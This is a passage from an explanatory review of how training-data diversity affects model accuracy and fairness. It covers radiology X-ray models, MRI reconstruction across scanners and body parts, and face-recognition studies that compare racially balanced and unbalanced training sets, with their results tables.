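The experiments suggest that separation and sensitivity are often related. When the researchers retrained whole networks or trained new ones from scratch, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the data and the type of training. For two large radiology models, each pretrained on over a million images, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. The hypothesis is therefore a useful guide, though at a correlation of 0.33 separation explains only about a tenth of the variation in sensitivity.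 The researchers also trained a model to place groups closer together. Separation fell by about 13%, and the effect of a group's share, which had been only about 1 point, disappeared.

In most of these experiments, the models had already been trained on the groups with a 0% share in the first round, so the models trained from scratch are a better test. These also lost more accuracy on missing groups when those groups were well separated from the rest, and their sensitivity was up to ten times that of models in which only the last layer was changed.

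Equipment and technique generally separated images more than demographics did. In the two radiology models, X-ray angle and procedure type separated images most, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the training set by angle or procedure raised the groups' average accuracy by 2 or 3 points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect. These results agree with the X-ray results of Compton and colleagues, whose models separated hospitals almost perfectly and were often sensitive to which hospitals they trained on.

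Patients' ethnicity may still matter. The researchers compared broad pairs such as white and non-white, which could hide a group that needs its own data, and they warn against using the result to avoid collecting data from marginalised groups.

### MRI scans from many machines

Varied equipment in the training data has a clearer benefit in MRI reconstruction. An MRI scan is slow because the machine has to take many measurements. To save time, it can take only a quarter of them, and a network then estimates the full image. Researchers train such networks by removing three quarters of the measurements from complete scans and having the network restore the image.

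Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, first tested whether specialised networks do better than one trained on mixed data. They trained one network on knees, one on brains and one on both, and made similar comparisons for magnet strength and type of image. The combined network did as well as each specialist, even when they halved its training set to rule out an advantage from size. Mixing therefore did not hurt performance, unlike in the X-ray experiments. One likely reason is that reconstruction involves no diagnosis that a network could infer from the scanner.

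They then trained networks on 13 datasets totaling about 413,000 images and tested them on four others. The table gives the scores of their best type of network on a measure of visual difference from the true image, where lower is better. The last column gives the score of a network trained on the same dataset it was tested on, which is roughly the best result to hope for.

| Test data | Trained on knees | Trained on brains | Trained on 13 datasets | Trained on the test's own source |
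|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains, side view | 0.306 | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 |
| Various body parts, Stanford | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 |
| Knees, New York | 0.201 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Brains, weak magnet | 0.344 | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 |

The varied network did best on all four unseen datasets and lost almost nothing on the standard knee and brain tests. It nearly matched the ideal result on the first two unseen datasets but did only slightly better than the brain network on the last.

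Two of the four datasets also came from collections that were partly in the training data. The model had been trained on top and front views from the same collection as the side-view brain images, and on other kinds of image from the same collection as the weak-magnet images. The numbers of people in each part match, so some people may appear in both training and testing. The Stanford dataset is a fairer test, and it showed a real but modest gain.

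The varied training set was also several times as large as either of the others, so the table doesn't show whether diversity or scale made the difference. Lin and Heckel partly allowed for this in smaller experiments, where they compared networks by effective robustness. Networks trained on several kinds of scan did better on a new kind than their ordinary accuracy predicted, even compared with networks trained on the single most helpful kind. Reconstruction was better when the nearest training images were closer to the test images, so a varied set may help mainly because it is more likely to contain something close to the new scan.

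Later training on a single source undid some of the benefit. When the researchers trained the varied networks further on one of the four new datasets, the networks improved on that dataset and got worse on all the others. Training for too long had a similar effect. A network trained on brain scans kept improving slightly on brains after 15 passes through the data, while its results on knees got worse.

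Almost all of this variety was in machines, body parts and types of image, and the study didn't compare patients by age, sex or ethnicity. Its closest comparison was between healthy and ill people. Networks trained on 4,500 brain images without visible disease reconstructed tumours and other abnormalities just as well as networks whose training data also included 2,500 images of such abnormalities. The researchers suggest that reconstruction depends on small local patterns, which healthy brains also contain. But a network could hardly learn to diagnose tumours without examples of them.

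### Are balanced sets of faces the fairest?

Equipment matters less in face recognition, where the usual concern is who appears in the training data. These systems typically decide whether two photographs show the same person. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, describe how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a system wrongly matched his face to a suspect's. They also cite a US government test in which false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Many systems from Chinese developers made fewer false matches on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data contributes to these differences.

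Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested whether equal shares give the fairest results. They used a collection that sorts people into four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, and built 89 training sets with different mixes. Every set had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each, so this is a true fixed-budget comparison. They measured unfairness by the variance of the four groups' accuracies,

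variance = average of (group's accuracy − mean accuracy)².

The table shows five of the mixes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| African only | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
| Caucasian only | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 40.9 |
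| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

Training on African faces alone gave a higher mean and a lower variance than training on equal shares of the four groups, and Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that balanced data is neither necessary nor sufficient for balanced results. The table also shows a problem with using low variance as the goal. The mix with the lowest variance did worse than equal shares on all four groups. Training on half African and half Caucasian faces did better than equal shares on all four, including the Asian and Indian faces left out of training, yet it counts as less fair when judged by variance.

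These results are less certain than they look. In one comparison of nearly balanced training sets, replacing 83 Indian people with African people in a set of 5,000 lowered the variance from 13.3 to 10.4, so chance could explain some of the differences. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that faces filled much more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training pictures than in the test pictures. Adding Asian faces to the mix therefore also added badly matched framing, which may be why those mixes did poorly. Even on Asian faces, a model trained only on Asian faces scored 66.0%, below the 71.1% of a model trained only on African faces.

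Kolla and Savadamuthu used the same collections but cropped and aligned every face first. They trained on all the pictures of each group, about 300,000, and on every combination of groups. This time, the best single group to train on was always the group being tested. Training on African faces alone gave a much wider spread of accuracies than training on all four groups (a standard deviation of 4.7 points against 1.1), the reverse of the earlier finding. Better cropping may explain this, though they also used many more pictures.

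Their sets with three groups were all about the same size, which makes it possible to see what a group's own pictures are worth.

| Faces in the test | Group included, with two others | Group left out |
|---|---|---|
| African | 93.6–94.2% | 83.1% |
| Asian | 93.3–94.7% | 85.6% |
| Caucasian | 96.0–96.6% | 92.1% |
| Indian | 94.2–94.7% | 92.1% |

Every group did worse when left out of the training data, but scores fell by more than 10 points for African faces and only 2 or 3 for Indian faces. Kolla and Savadamuthu found that the model placed African faces furthest from the other groups, each of which had another group close to it. This resembles the hypothesis of Alloula and colleagues, since groups far from the rest need their own data most.

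Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) later found a similar effect with a different type of model in *Frequency Matters*. When they left African faces out of the training set, accuracy on African faces fell from 92.9% to 80.3%. This also shrank the training set by a quarter, but the smaller size probably explains little of the loss. When Kolla and Savadamuthu removed the African pictures from their full set, accuracy on the other three groups fell by only about 1 point each.

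The two main studies also offer some evidence on whether variety helps with a group that is missing from the training data. Kolla and Savadamuthu trained models without African faces and tested them on African faces. Accuracy was 71% to 75% with one other group in training, 80% to 81% with two and 83% with three, but each added group also brought 300,000 more pictures. In Gwilliam and colleagues' fixed-size experiment, training on Caucasian faces alone gave 66.5% on African faces, and no mixture of two groups without African faces did better than 64.8%. The rise in the larger study may therefore have come from scale. The framing problem makes this comparison uncertain too, and repeating it with cropped faces at a fixed size would show whether variety itself helps.

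A large unbalanced training set can also give better accuracy for every group than a smaller balanced one. Kolla and Savadamuthu trained a model on about 5 million pictures, 76% of them of Caucasian faces. It was about 2 percentage points more accurate on every group than the model trained on 1.25 million balanced pictures, and the spread in accuracy across groups was almost the same in points. But it was less equal in relative terms, making 3.3 times as many mistakes on African faces as on Caucasian ones, compared with 1.7 times for the balanced model.

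### Equal numbers of what?

In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) reply that Gwilliam and colleagues' equal sets were not really balanced, because two people labelled "Asian" may differ greatly in how strongly a classifier associates their faces with that label. Neto and colleagues scored each person by averaging the strength of this association over that person's pictures, then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring person from whichever group had the lowest average. This left the groups with unequal numbers of people but more equal average scores.

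Models trained on these sets were fairer and more accurate than models trained on sets of similar size with equal numbers of people from each group. When the researchers kept half of the African identities, accuracy on African faces ranged from 90.0% to 92.8% depending on which half they kept.

This supports the idea that a head count is a crude measure of diversity, but the remedy discards the people who fit their label least well, some of whom may have mixed ancestry or an unusual appearance. The main test uses the same four labels, so it may not show how much worse the model performs on these people.

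Balancing by sex has also had disappointing results. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an experiment in which Vítor Albiero and colleagues trained networks from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of pictures of each sex. According to Huber and colleagues, they concluded that this does not necessarily reduce bias. Related work has traced part of the gap between men and women to hairstyles that cover more of the face, which balancing the data would not change.

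The tests have the same weakness as the training sets. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, show that test sets described as balanced differ between groups in things known to affect accuracy. Their replacement also balances head angle, brightness and image quality. Most of these studies test on Racial Faces in the Wild, which has equal numbers of pairs for its four groups. But Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that women make up only 1.6% of its African faces, compared with 26% to 32% in the other groups, so its scores for African faces are almost entirely scores for men. The test also uses the hardest pairs of different people within each group, as *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out, so its error rates are probably higher than they would be for random pairs.
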